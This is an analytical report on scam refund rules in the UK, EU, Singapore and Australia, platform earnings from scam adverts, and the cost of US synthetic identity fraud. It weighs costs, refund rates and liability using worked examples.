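Payment firms' total refund bill did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller sum. Fraud fell by £73 million, which saved them about £39 million at the old refund rate of 54%, and the higher rate added the same amount back. The effect varied widely between firms. One saved £14 million a year, another paid £18 million more, and at one firm the increase came to 2.6% of revenue.

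Other costs did rise, by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Most of this went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. The estimate is scaled up from the answers of 17 firms, which had trouble separating spending caused by the rule from spending they would have done anyway. According to Frontier, most firms could absorb the cost in the short term. It found no clear evidence that the rule had driven any firms out of the market.

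Frontier weighs these costs against the fall in fraud. It leaves out the higher refunds because each extra pound a victim receives comes from a payment firm.

| Step | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in scam losses | £73 million |
| Minus firms' extra costs | £44 million to £56 million |
| **Net benefit on measured losses** | **£17 million to £29 million** |
| Plus an assumed fall in scams that victims report later | £18 million |
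| Minus the rise in international scams | £39 million |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **-£4 million to £8 million** |

The £18 million is for scams that victims report more than six months later. Frontier assumes these fell at the same rate as the others, because they tend to involve larger sums, which give firms at least as much reason to act.

The £39 million deduction is for displacement, where criminals move to payments the rule does not cover. Losses from international transfers were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. Deducting the whole increase probably overstates displacement, because it assumes the rule caused all of it. But if the displacement happened and the £18 million fall did not, the rule cost between £10 million and £22 million more than it saved.

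Frontier still believes the true net benefit is positive, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but nobody can measure it. The money figures also leave out victims' distress. Frontier estimates there were 34,800 fewer scams a year, and 85% of victims in a survey described long-term effects.

The crypto figures are harder to interpret. Scam payments to exchanges rose from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but the growth began well before the rule. Many of these payments are already in the data behind the £73 million, so deducting them would count them twice. The consumer group Which? has also pointed to a sharp increase in scam transfers within the same bank.

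### Why 65%, 88% and 97% are all refund rates

The first two percentages measure nearly the same refunds against different totals. Suppose a bank's customers lose £1,000 to scams, and £260 of that doesn't qualify for a refund because it went to crypto exchanges or falls outside the rule for another reason. If the bank refunds £650, it has refunded 65% of all the losses and 88% of the £740 that qualifies.

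Frontier's 65% is the first kind of rate. It includes most losses the rule does not cover, so it can be used to compare the years before and after the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) publishes the second kind. By the end of March 2026, firms had refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money in claims they had accepted as reimbursable. Wrongly rejecting a claim does not lower this rate, because rejected claims are left out of it. Customers had made about 438,300 claims, and firms had accepted about 301,500 of them.

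The 97% figure comes from the Payment Systems Regulator's announcement welcoming the evaluation. The regulator described it as the share of "claims in-scope of the policy" that firms reimburse, but did not show how it calculated the figure. It may be what remains after subtracting the 3% of claims that firms reject for lack of caution.

The 65% figure is a useful guide to a victim's chances of a refund, but the rate for her own bank is a better one because rates varied widely between firms. Firms that had signed the old code refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and the others between 21% and 45%. Some of the gap comes from how firms record claims and how many of their customers send money to crypto exchanges.

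Firms also apply the rule differently. One rejected more than a quarter of its cases for lack of caution, while others rejected none for that reason. The share of claims in which firms identified a vulnerable customer ranged from 2% to 38%. Firms that had not signed the old code deducted an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at firms that had.

### Why the banks report rising losses

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, replied on the day the evaluation came out that APP fraud had in fact risen by 19% in 2025. It put the year's losses at £576.4 million, of which banks returned 61%, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

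The main difference is that UK Finance counts a scam in the year the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim pays. Someone who sent money to a fake investment scheme in early 2024 and discovered the fraud in 2025 adds to UK Finance's 2025 total, although the payment predates the rule. Frontier cites an average delay of up to 18 months for investment scams. That figure comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a company that represents victims, and such cases may be slower than most.

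Investment scams account for most of the increase in losses. UK Finance (2026) reported that losses from them rose by 40% to £221.5 million, an increase of about £63 million out of a total increase of roughly £92 million. When Frontier left out investment scams and regrouped its own data by claim date, its trends broadly matched UK Finance's.

The two also cover different payments and years. UK Finance includes international transfers and £75.6 million of business losses. It compares 2025 with 2024, when firms were already tightening their controls, while Frontier's comparison starts from 2023.

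Delay cannot be the whole explanation, because losses from purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive, rose by 20% in 2025, and buyers usually notice these scams quickly. Frontier also found that the number of small scams rose again in the spring and summer of that year.

APP losses have continued to rise, reaching £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Investment scams made up £126.3 million of the total. If the average delay is 18 months, the investment claims that banks closed in that half-year date from around the second half of 2024, just as the rule began. Claims closed in 2027 will be a much better test of Frontier's assumption that slow-to-surface scams fell too. If those claims are still rising, the £18 million in Frontier's calculation will be hard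 to defend.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

FINTRAIL, a financial crime consultancy, warned that customers might make risky payments because they could count on a refund, a problem economists call moral hazard. Others feared that many people would make false claims.

Frontier found no evidence of either. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, and 0.5% because they had confirmed the customer was lying. The *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier. Claim numbers then kept growing until about November 2025 and levelled off.

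The rejection figures are weak evidence, however. Because a bank must prove gross negligence, it will usually have to refund customers who were merely careless, and their claims will look like any others. Firms told Frontier that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. A few also suspected more false claims than they could prove.

A better reason to doubt that refunds led people to take more risks is that few knew about them. In a survey in January 2025, three months after the rule began, only 24% of consumers were aware of it, and only half of scam victims sought their money back. The first year is therefore a poor guide to how customers will behave once most of them know about the rule.

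If people do become more careless, it will most likely happen with purchase scams. A buyer who suspects that an offer of a cheap phone is a scam might buy it anyway if the bank will cover the loss. The average purchase scam in the first half of 2026 cost about £690, so a £100 excess still gives her some reason to be careful.

### What the figures can show about AI

Frontier did not measure how many scams involved AI. It mentions AI mainly as a reason to think that fraud would have grown without the rule, an assumption it did not test. Losses from the scams it counted fell while voice cloning and chatbots became cheaper and better. This could mean that banks' controls improved faster than the new tools, or that criminals rarely used the tools in these scams.

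The breakdown by scam type does not clearly show AI's effect either. Losses from impersonation scams fell by 12% in 2025, even though a cloned voice should be especially useful for posing as a bank official or a company's chief executive. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts these losses, and those from fake-executive scams, at their lowest levels on record. Purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. AI can write the adverts and messages used in those scams, and both City AM and Which? link the rise in APP fraud to AI, but a scam that starts online may involve no AI.

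The rule can still reduce AI-enabled fraud even if nobody detects the use of AI. A bank can stop a scam by looking for newly opened accounts that receive large sums from strangers, or by holding an unusual payment, whether a person or a machine made the call. If the scammer used a cloned voice, the rule does not require the company whose software cloned it to pay anything.

### Where the scams begin

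Online platforms and phone companies do not contribute to the refunds, although some other countries have begun to make them share such losses. UK Finance calls this an "asymmetry of liability" and wants both industries to help pay for prevention. Its member banks would benefit from this, but its figures show that most scams start outside the banks.

In the first half of 2026, 58% of APP cases began online and 16% began through phone networks, but each group accounted for 33% of the money lost. The average loss was about £4,700 for scams that began with a call or text and £1,300 for those that began online. Case counts alone make phone companies look much less important than they are.

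Frontier's results show that banks could prevent some fraud at a cost close to the savings. Frontier was not asked to compare the rule with alternatives, so it is unclear from its results whether others could have prevented the fraud for less. For example, removing a fraudulent advert might protect thousands of people for less than it costs their banks to question each payment.

The Payment Systems Regulator promised in its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) that in December 2026 it would publish a report on the platforms fraudsters used most in 2024 and 2025 and open a formal consultation on changing the refund rule. Neither had appeared by early December.

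The consultation will cover refund claims that firms cannot settle within 35 business days and whether firms should have to collect data on platforms every year. It may also lead to clearer guidance on the standard of caution and on transfers between a customer's own accounts. Over the summer, the regulator planned to discuss the 13-month reporting limit, which matters most to victims of investment scams. If the average delay is close to 18 months, many of them will discover the fraud too late to claim. The regulator plans to announce its decision in May 2027 and put any changes into effect within six months.

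## Rules that make online platforms and phone companies share the loss

Britain's refund rule makes only banks and other payment firms pay, but the European Union, Singapore and Australia have designed rules that can make online platforms or phone companies pay too. An EU bank will be able to recover some refunds from an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up. In Singapore, a phone company pays for certain phishing losses if it failed to block scam texts. In Australia, victims will be able to claim compensation from banks, phone companies and platforms that did too little to stop a scam.

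Suppose Helen sees a social media advertisement in which a famous economist appears to recommend a trading company. A criminal made the video with AI. She clicks on it, an "adviser" phones her, and she transfers 20,000 euros or dollars to the company's account at another bank. Two weeks earlier, her bank had reported the same advertisement to the site after another customer lost money, but the site left it running.

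The platform would owe nothing under the EU's new payment rules or Singapore's framework, even though these facts are about as damaging to it as they could be. The Australian duties that might require it to pay do not start until 31 March 2027.

### What an EU bank must refund

Customers in Europe bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers ("credit transfers") in 2024, according to the *Report on payment fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). Their share is so high mainly because existing EU law gives customers a refund for unauthorised payments but generally not for payments that a criminal tricked them into sending. British customers bore about 35% of losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud in the first year of compulsory refunds, although that figure leaves out unauthorised payments.

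The EU's Payment Services Regulation will help only some of these victims. The final compromise text is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 April.

If Helen reads her passcode to a caller with her son's cloned voice and the caller sends the money, the payment is unauthorised. Her bank must refund her by the end of the next business day, less up to €50, unless it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence, in which case it has 15 business days to investigate. Unlike an American bank, it can leave her with the whole loss if it proves she was grossly negligent. The regulation's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret it, describe gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness". They list the novelty and complexity of the fraud among the factors to consider, which should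 help someone deceived by a good voice clone.

The regulation also entitles consumers to a refund for some payments they were tricked into making. It applies when someone poses as the customer's own bank or other payment service provider and uses a channel attributed to it, such as its phone number, email address, website or app. A convincing copy of the website or app also counts. The customer must report the fraud to the bank and the police without undue delay. Within 15 business days of receiving the police report, the bank must either refund the full amount or justify its refusal, and it must prove any fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

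This definition does not cover someone who poses as a police officer, a tax official or a relative. If a criminal clones the voice of Helen's bank adviser and calls from what looks like the bank's number, the bank must refund her, but she has no right to this refund if he clones her son's voice. If he imitates the adviser but calls from an ordinary mobile number, the bank can argue that he did not use one of its channels.

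The recitals give two reasons for not refunding every fraudulent payment. Doing so would be "disproportionate and financially very costly", and it might make customers less careful. The second reason does not explain why refunds should depend on whom the criminal imitates, since a mother fooled by an imitation of her son's voice is no more careless than one fooled by an imitation of her bank. A better argument is that a bank can help protect its own phone number and website, which the regulation requires it to try to do, but cannot protect the son's voice. This only partly justifies the difference, because the bank can hold a suspicious payment in either case.

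Helen would probably fail if she argued that the payment was unauthorised because a deceived person never really consents. One recital invites courts to consider the conditions under which a customer consented, but if deception always cancelled consent, the separate refund for bank impersonation would be unnecessary.

Member states may grant more generous refunds for the authorised transfers that the regulation already covers. It is unclear whether this lets them extend refunds to payments made to fraudsters posing as relatives. The European Commission must review the scope of the impersonation refund, but its report is not due until seven years after the regulation enters into force.

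### Refunds when a bank's controls fail

A customer who does not qualify for the impersonation refund may still get her money back if a bank neglected its own controls.

| What went wrong | Consequence for the payer |
|---|---|
| A bank failed to check properly whether the recipient's name matched the account, and a defective payment resulted | Her bank refunds the transfer and recovers the money from the recipient's bank if that bank was at fault |
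| Her bank had objective reasons to suspect fraud but did not suspend the payment | She bears no loss |
| The receiving bank had "clear and incontrovertible" reasons to suspect fraud but released the money | She bears no loss |
| Her bank cannot show that both banks monitored the payment for fraud | Her bank refunds the payment |

These rules apply whether the criminal imitated a banker, a son or an economist. In the last three cases, the customer loses her protection only if she acted fraudulently, not if she was careless. The banks must also prove that they met their duties, which helps Helen because she cannot know what their software detected.

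The name check will not help her if it worked correctly. The bank may have warned her that the name did not match, or the name may have matched because the criminal opened an account in the name of the fake trading company. She also cannot rely on the payment being unusual, because the regulation does not treat that alone as grounds for suspicion. Her bank has about ten seconds to decide on an instant transfer and does not have to contact her first.

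A bank with poor monitoring software will also find fewer reasons to suspect fraud. If the software misses an obvious scam, the bank can argue that it monitored the payment and found nothing suspicious. The regulation directs the EBA to draft technical standards for monitoring, which will largely determine whether that defence succeeds.

### When a platform must repay the bank

A bank's right of recourse applies to hosting services, which store users' content and include social media sites, online marketplaces and web hosts. A hosting service must compensate the bank if illegal content on the service led to the fraudulent payment and the service has lost its legal protection under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. A host keeps that protection while it does not know of the illegal content or of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows of either,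 it must act quickly to remove the content to stay protected.

Suppose a criminal copies a bank's website and advertises the copy on a social network. The bank reports the advertisement on day 3, and the network removes it on day 10. Three customers enter their login details on the fake site and lose €8,000 each, on days 2, 4 and 9. The bank refunds all three. It can recover the first refund from the network only if the network already knew about the advertisement from another source. It has a strong claim for the third. Its claim for the second depends on whether one day was long enough for the network to act, and the law sets no deadline in hours.

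When payment fraud originates in online content, the regulation requires banks to notify the hosting service without undue delay. A notice precise enough to make the illegality clear gives the host knowledge of the content, so each report can begin the period in which the host must act or risk liability.

However, a bank can recover a refund from a platform only if the refund was for an unauthorised payment or for bank impersonation. Helen's transfer to the fake trading company was neither, because she authorised it and nobody posed as her bank. Her bank therefore has no claim against the platform under the regulation, even though the bank had reported the advertisement two weeks earlier. This is true even if the bank has to refund her because it ignored signs of fraud, or chooses to refund her out of goodwill.

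This leaves out a large share of the harm. UK Finance reports that investment scams accounted for 38% of APP losses in Britain in 2025.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU will have a separate duty to check advertisers of regulated financial services. Before accepting an advertisement, they must ask for evidence that the advertiser is authorised or acts for an authorised firm. They must turn away advertisers who provide none and make their best efforts to check the evidence they receive, as far as they can do so proportionately with automated tools.

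This could have kept the fake economist off the site even if nobody had reported him. But a criminal can copy a real firm's registration number, or present the video as a news interview that mentions no financial product. Only the Commission enforces the duty against these platforms, and a fine would not compensate Helen.

Phone companies must take technical and organisational measures against impersonation fraud, including false caller numbers, but the regulation gives banks no comparable right to recover refunds from them. Within five years, the Commission must report on how well the duties of platforms and phone companies are working and whether further rules are needed.

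### When the EU rules will apply

As of early December 2026, the regulation is not yet law. The Commission first published it on 28 June 2023, according to PwC's *EU's new payments framework* (2026), and negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the deal by 50 votes to 2 in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee backed the rules again on 1 December, and according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), the final vote is on 14 December.

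The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. The rules on name checks apply after 27 months. If the EU publishes it in January 2027, the refund for bank impersonation will start around November 2028 and liability for failed name checks around May 2029.

### Singapore's order of payment

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since 16 December 2024. It is a set of guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates phone companies. It covers mobile network operators as well as banks and payment firms that issue protected accounts (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams*, 2024).

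Under the guidelines, a bank must block high-risk actions for 12 hours after a customer activates a digital security token, which approves logins and payments from her phone. It must also send real-time alerts about those actions and about outgoing payments, and offer a 24-hour reporting line and a "kill switch" that lets customers freeze their own accounts. Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* notes that the authorities added a duty of fraud surveillance after a public consultation. Banks must look for payments that rapidly drain an account, and block or delay them.

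Phone companies have duties only for text messages. They must block texts that display an organisation's name unless these come through authorised distributors. They must also filter texts for known malicious links. The authorities included phone companies because banks use texts as an official way to contact customers and phone companies run the infrastructure, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing*.

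The framework assigns the loss in a fixed order, called a "waterfall". Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) described this order when the authorities proposed it. Suppose a customer receives a text that seems to come from her bank, enters her login details on a fake website, and loses S$20,000. If the bank failed one of its duties and this led to the loss, it pays the full amount, even if the phone company failed too. If only the phone company failed, it pays. If both met all their duties, the customer bears the loss.

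A list of specific duties is much easier to administer than a general standard of care, because an investigator can check whether the bank sent an alert or the phone company filtered a link. But it weakens the phone company's incentive to block scam texts, because the company doesn't bear the loss when the bank has also failed in its duties. If banks fall short in 30% of the cases in which a text filter fails, a filter that prevents $100 of losses saves the phone company only $70. A bank that has met all its listed duties also gains nothing from the framework by doing more.

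The framework covers few of the scams for which AI seems most useful. IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023) limits it to unauthorised transactions that arise from phishing, so it does not apply to payments that victims make themselves. According to Deloitte, the criminal must also impersonate a legitimate entity, and the rules exclude malware and offline scams. A text written by a chatbot and sent in a bank's name could lead to a payout. But if a scammer used AI to imitate Helen's son, she could not get a payout even if she had given the scammer her passcode, because a relative is not the kind of entity the rules cover. Social media sites have no duties under the framework and are not included in the order of payment.

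### Australia's duty to take reasonable steps

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, phone companies and digital platforms such as social media sites. Its six principles require them to govern scam risks and to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. Three of the principles require firms to take "reasonable steps", according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*, and separate codes for each industry will set out more specific steps. The framework concerns attempts to deceive consumers, so it can cover payments that victims authorised.

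A company that breaches its duties faces civil penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue it for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin. The penalties do not go to victims. Helen would first complain to the companies involved. If that failed, she could go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free dispute service. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* describes AFCA as the single outside scheme for complaints against all three industries. This helps people who cannot afford to sue a platform, although AFCA will have to work out what each company should have done.

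The government has also proposed that companies automatically compensate victims with verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation. Baker McKenzie's *Australia Scams Prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) says the proposal is in a position paper on how companies handle complaints, published for consultation in May. Helen's A$20,000 loss would be far above the limit.

By early December 2026, Australia had set up the framework, but its main duties had not yet started. The government designated the three industries on 22 May, effective the next day, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). An instrument dated 31 August, published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), makes exceptions for some companies in each industry and defines tests based on active Australian users and revenue. Companies had to join AFCA by 1 September.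 Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, and ASIC expects others to start by the end of that year. The government is still developing the codes.

A November 2025 draft would have required AFCA to accept complaints under the framework from 1 January 2027, according to Ashurst. Even if that date still holds, there will be few grounds for complaint until most of the duties begin three months later.

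Australian victims will face more uncertainty than British ones because compensation in Australia will depend on each company's conduct. A victim there may get nothing if every company took reasonable steps.

### The deepfake advertisement under all three

The table applies each set of rules to Helen's 20,000 transfer, as if all the planned duties were already in force.

| | EU | Singapore | Australia |
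|---|---|---|---|
| Her bank | Pays only if a required control failed | Pays nothing | Pays if it breached its duties |
| The platform that ignored the report | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Probably has to pay something |
| The phone company that carried the adviser's calls | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays if it breached its duties |
| Helen | Bears the loss unless a control failed | Bears the loss | Bears whatever she cannot recover |

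In Australia, Helen's strongest claim is against the platform. A bank had reported the advertisement to the platform, and leaving it up for two weeks is hard to describe as a reasonable step. The platform may reply that Helen's bank should have questioned a first payment of A$20,000 to an unknown company. If AFCA assigned half the responsibility to the platform and half to the bank, each would pay A$10,000.

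A small change in the criminal's method would reverse the European result. Suppose the same advertisement led Helen to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the criminal then sent the €20,000 himself. Her bank would normally have to refund her, and it could recover the money from the platform. In both cases the platform sold the advertising space and ignored a warning, but whether it has to pay €20,000 or nothing depends on what happened after Helen left its site.

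### What scam advertisements earn

Platforms earn revenue from a fraudulent advertisement until somebody removes it. The best evidence of how much they earn is a Reuters report, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (Horwitz, 2025). According to the report, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had projected internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The estimate includes products such as illegal gambling, so the figure for scams alone would be lower.

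According to the same documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. The higher rates were meant to discourage them, but Meta also earned more from each advertisement they still bought.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he did not provide a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months. The fall may reflect real progress, but users report only the scams they recognise, and better deepfakes are harder to recognise.

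Reuters also described an internal Meta document estimating revenue from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. Meta expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion. If those figures are roughly right, the expected fines were too small to make these advertisements unprofitable. Meta had other reasons to remove scams, since users who lose money may leave and honest advertisers may not want to appear beside fraud.

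The EU can impose larger fines. The European Commission has accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026), published on 3 December. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would have been nearly $10 billion in 2024. That is less than the $16 billion estimate but probably more than the part of that sum earned in the EU. Australia's maximum of A$50 million is much smaller, but the total could grow quickly if courts treat each failure as a separate contravention.

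### Whether liability after notice rewards not looking

Critics of the EU approach can argue that a platform liable only for what happens after a warning can lose money by checking advertisers. Suppose a criminal pays a platform $5,000 for an ad campaign that will cost victims $100,000, and a $1,000 check would expose him. If the platform skips the check and removes the campaign as soon as it is warned, it keeps the $5,000 and owes nothing. Checking first would leave it $6,000 worse off, because it would pay for the check and lose the sale. If it had to bear half of the victims' losses, skipping the check would cost it $50,000.

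The platform cannot tell in advance which campaign to check, so whether checks are worthwhile also depends on how common scams are. If one campaign in 20 is fraudulent, the platform spends $20,000 on checks to prevent $100,000 of losses. If one in 200 is fraudulent, the checks cost $200,000, which is more than the losses they prevent.

EU law removes one reason for platforms not to look for scams. Under the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its protection from liability merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. A platform that finds a scam keeps that protection if it removes the scam quickly, but risks losing it if it leaves the scam up.

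That could matter a great deal for a company with a threshold like the one Reuters described. If a platform's software rates an advertiser as 80% likely to be a fraudster and the platform keeps selling him space, a bank could argue that the platform was aware of facts that made the fraud apparent. The platform would answer that a statistical score amounts only to suspicion. If courts side with the bank, a platform could reduce its liability by removing suspicious advertisers, but also by keeping less precise scores.

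Banks can make a platform aware of fraud by reporting what they find, and the EU regulation requires them to do so. But a bank usually learns of a fraudulent advertisement from a customer who has already paid, and criminals can replace a banned account with a new one. Banks also gain little financially from reporting investment scams, since they rarely have to refund the victims.

The case against making platforms liable for content they haven't been notified about is stronger for ordinary posts than for advertisements. Checking everything that users write would be expensive and intrusive, and EU law bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor it. A platform has a contract with each advertiser, takes payment, and can review the advertisement before anyone sees it. The main burden of stricter liability would fall on honest advertisers, especially small or new firms that automated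 systems flag as risky.

Australia's approach avoids some of these problems because platforms have a duty to detect scams even if nobody reports them, so a platform that never looked could already be in breach. The codes or the courts will still have to decide how likely an advertisement must be to be a scam before a platform has to stop it. If the threshold is 95%, the platform will knowingly run many probable scams. If it is 50%, about half of the advertisers rejected with scores near that threshold will be honest.

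## Loans and cards opened for people who do not exist

A synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and false details. When a criminal borrows in that person's name, the lender has no genuine customer to bill, so it takes the first loss, often without learning that it was defrauded. The payments in the earlier sections all came out of a real customer's account, so that customer could ask for the money back.

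### From first application to default

Suppose a criminal obtains the Social Security number of Maya, a six-year-old, and attaches it to an invented adult named Daniel Marsh. The US government issues these numbers to track earnings and benefits, but lenders also use them to tell customers apart. Children's numbers are useful for this because nobody is likely to check a child's credit record for years. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed White Paper Looks at Synthetic Identity Payments Fraud* (2019) lists children and the elderly among the typical targets.

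The criminal applies for a credit card as "Daniel". The lender asks a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, and the bureau has no record of him. The lender refuses, but the application can lead the bureau to open a file in his name. After several more attempts, one lender gives him a card with a $500 limit. The criminal makes small purchases and pays every bill on time. A year or two later, another lender takes Daniel for a reliable young customer and offers him a limit of $15,000. The criminal spends all of it and disappears, which the Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2020) calls "busting out".

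Until that point, Daniel looks like any young adult with a first card. An earlier paper in the same series, *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019), cites an industry estimate that traditional fraud models fail to flag 85% to 95% of applicants who are probably synthetic.

Criminals were doing all this before generative AI, but AI makes it easier. According to the Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?*, the tools can produce identity documents and utility bills, generate faces that pass remote identity checks, and talk to a lender's staff. They can also send applications to many lenders at once and keep the resulting accounts active with ordinary-looking purchases. That last use may matter most, because maintaining a fake identity for a year or two takes patience, which probably limited how many one criminal could run.

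The banking industry's main response is *Mitigating AI-Powered Attacks Against Identity and Authentication*. The American Bankers Association wrote it with the Better Identity Coalition, which campaigns for stronger digital identification, and the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry security body. It was out by 26 March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). In Senate testimony for the bankers, Benda (2026) said the paper treats synthetic identities as one of three main AI-enabled threats, alongside deepfake impersonation and AI agents that take over accounts.

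Nobody knows what share of synthetic identities involves AI. A lender that never notices the fraud cannot record how the criminal made the documents.

### What happens to a $15,000 balance

Lenders wrote off an average of $15,000 per synthetic identity in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve's 2019 paper. Part of that may be interest and late fees, so lenders may have paid out somewhat less in cash.

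When Daniel stops paying, nobody answers the lender's letters and calls. American banks normally write off card debt once it is 180 days overdue. The lender might then sell the debt to a collection firm for four cents on the dollar. It would receive $600 and lose $14,400. The collection firm would lose its $600 too, because Daniel does not exist.

In the lender's books, this usually looks like ordinary bad debt. Many real customers borrow to their limit and stop paying after they lose a job or fall ill, and their records look much like Daniel's. No customer calls to say she never opened the account. GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a report by the audit office of Congress, says that many cases probably go undetected and end up as credit losses.

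If the lender knew that Daniel was invented, it could check identities more carefully. If it thinks he was a real person who defaulted, it has reason to charge more to people with short credit histories, or to turn them away. This would affect young adults and recent immigrants who had nothing to do with the fraud.

Now suppose the lender has 100,000 cards with an average balance of $4,000, and 200 invented customers cost it $14,400 each in a year. The total loss is $2.88 million, or $28.80 per card. To recover it through interest, the lender would have to raise its rate by 0.72 percentage points. Only customers who carry debt would bear this cost, because those who pay their bills in full every month pay no interest.

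No study appears to have measured how much of this cost lenders pass on. The closest evidence is about ordinary defaults. In *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform*, Tal Gross and colleagues (2021) studied a 2005 law that reduced lenders' losses by making bankruptcy harder. They estimated that 60% to 75% of the saving reached customers through lower card rates. If lenders passed on fraud losses at the same rate, customers would bear about $17 to $22 of the $28.80. But the law affected every lender at once, and competition would make it harder for a single lender with poor identity checks to pass on its losses.

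### The child whose number it was

Maya does not owe the $15,000, because she never agreed to borrow it. But her number is in Daniel's file, so when she applies for her first card or student loan, a lender may find the number linked to a stranger's unpaid debts and refuse her or demand more proof of who she is. A collection firm searching for Daniel by that number may also reach her family. One million children were victims of identity fraud in 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's 2019 paper, though that figure is not limited to synthetic identities.

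The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives Maya, or her parents while she is a child, the right to dispute false information with a credit bureau. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete whatever it cannot verify. If the family supplies an identity theft report and proof of identity, the bureau must block the fraudulent entries within four business days. Parents can also freeze the credit record of a child under 16 for free, even if the bureau has to create the record first.

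These rights work poorly against a synthetic identity. Maya's parents may ask for her credit record and learn that she has none, because the debts are in a record with Daniel's name and date of birth. For the same reason, a freeze on Maya's record may not stop a lender from obtaining the one in Daniel's name.

Compare a criminal who steals a whole identity. He opens the same card as Rachel Ortiz, a real nurse, with her true name, number and date of birth. Sooner or later a bill, a collector or a loan refusal alerts Rachel, and she disputes the debt. She can demand a copy of the application from the lender. Once a bureau has blocked the debt and notified the lender, the lender may not sell it or send it to collectors. The lender loses about as much as it did on Daniel, and Rachel loses many hours, but somebody has told the lender that it was fraud. (Different rules apply if a thief uses a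 card that Rachel already has.)

### How much lenders lose

The published estimates for the United States range from $182 million to $20 billion a year, mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 2016 | Lenders' losses, about 20% of all credit losses | Industry estimate cited by the Federal Reserve |
| $20 billion | 2020 | Losses of financial institutions | Vendor study cited by the Federal Reserve |
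| $182 million | 2021 | Suspected fraud in about 3,000 reports by financial institutions | Official count by the Treasury |
| $3.3 billion | Year ending 2024 | Credit available to suspected synthetic identities | Vendor estimate by TransUnion |

The official count is far too low to measure total losses, since lenders can report only what they notice. The average report covers about $61,000, four times the average write-off in 2016, which suggests that lenders mainly report large cases or group several accounts together. By comparison, $6 billion in losses at $15,000 per borrower would mean 400,000 invented borrowers in 2016 alone.

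The Federal Reserve warns that its figures are illustrative, because firms define and detect this fraud in different ways. The $20 billion figure it published in 2022 alongside guidance for lenders came from FiVerity, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

The most recent estimate, $3.3 billion, comes from TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells fraud detection. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) calls this figure "exposure", which TransUnion defined in an earlier analysis as the total credit that synthetic identities can draw on across car loans, credit cards and some other borrowing. Car lenders accounted for $1.8 billion in the first half of 2023. Exposure overstates losses if a lender closes an account before the criminal empties it, and understates them if the bureau misses some identities or types of credit. TransUnion's *H1 2026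 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) says the true exposure may be larger.

Criminals cannot steal more than the credit available to them, so $20 billion of losses in 2020 is hard to reconcile with $3.3 billion of exposure four years later. Either the fraud shrank sharply, which few people in the industry believe, or at least one figure is badly wrong for the market as a whole. Losses in the low billions seem the safer guess, but the evidence is thin.

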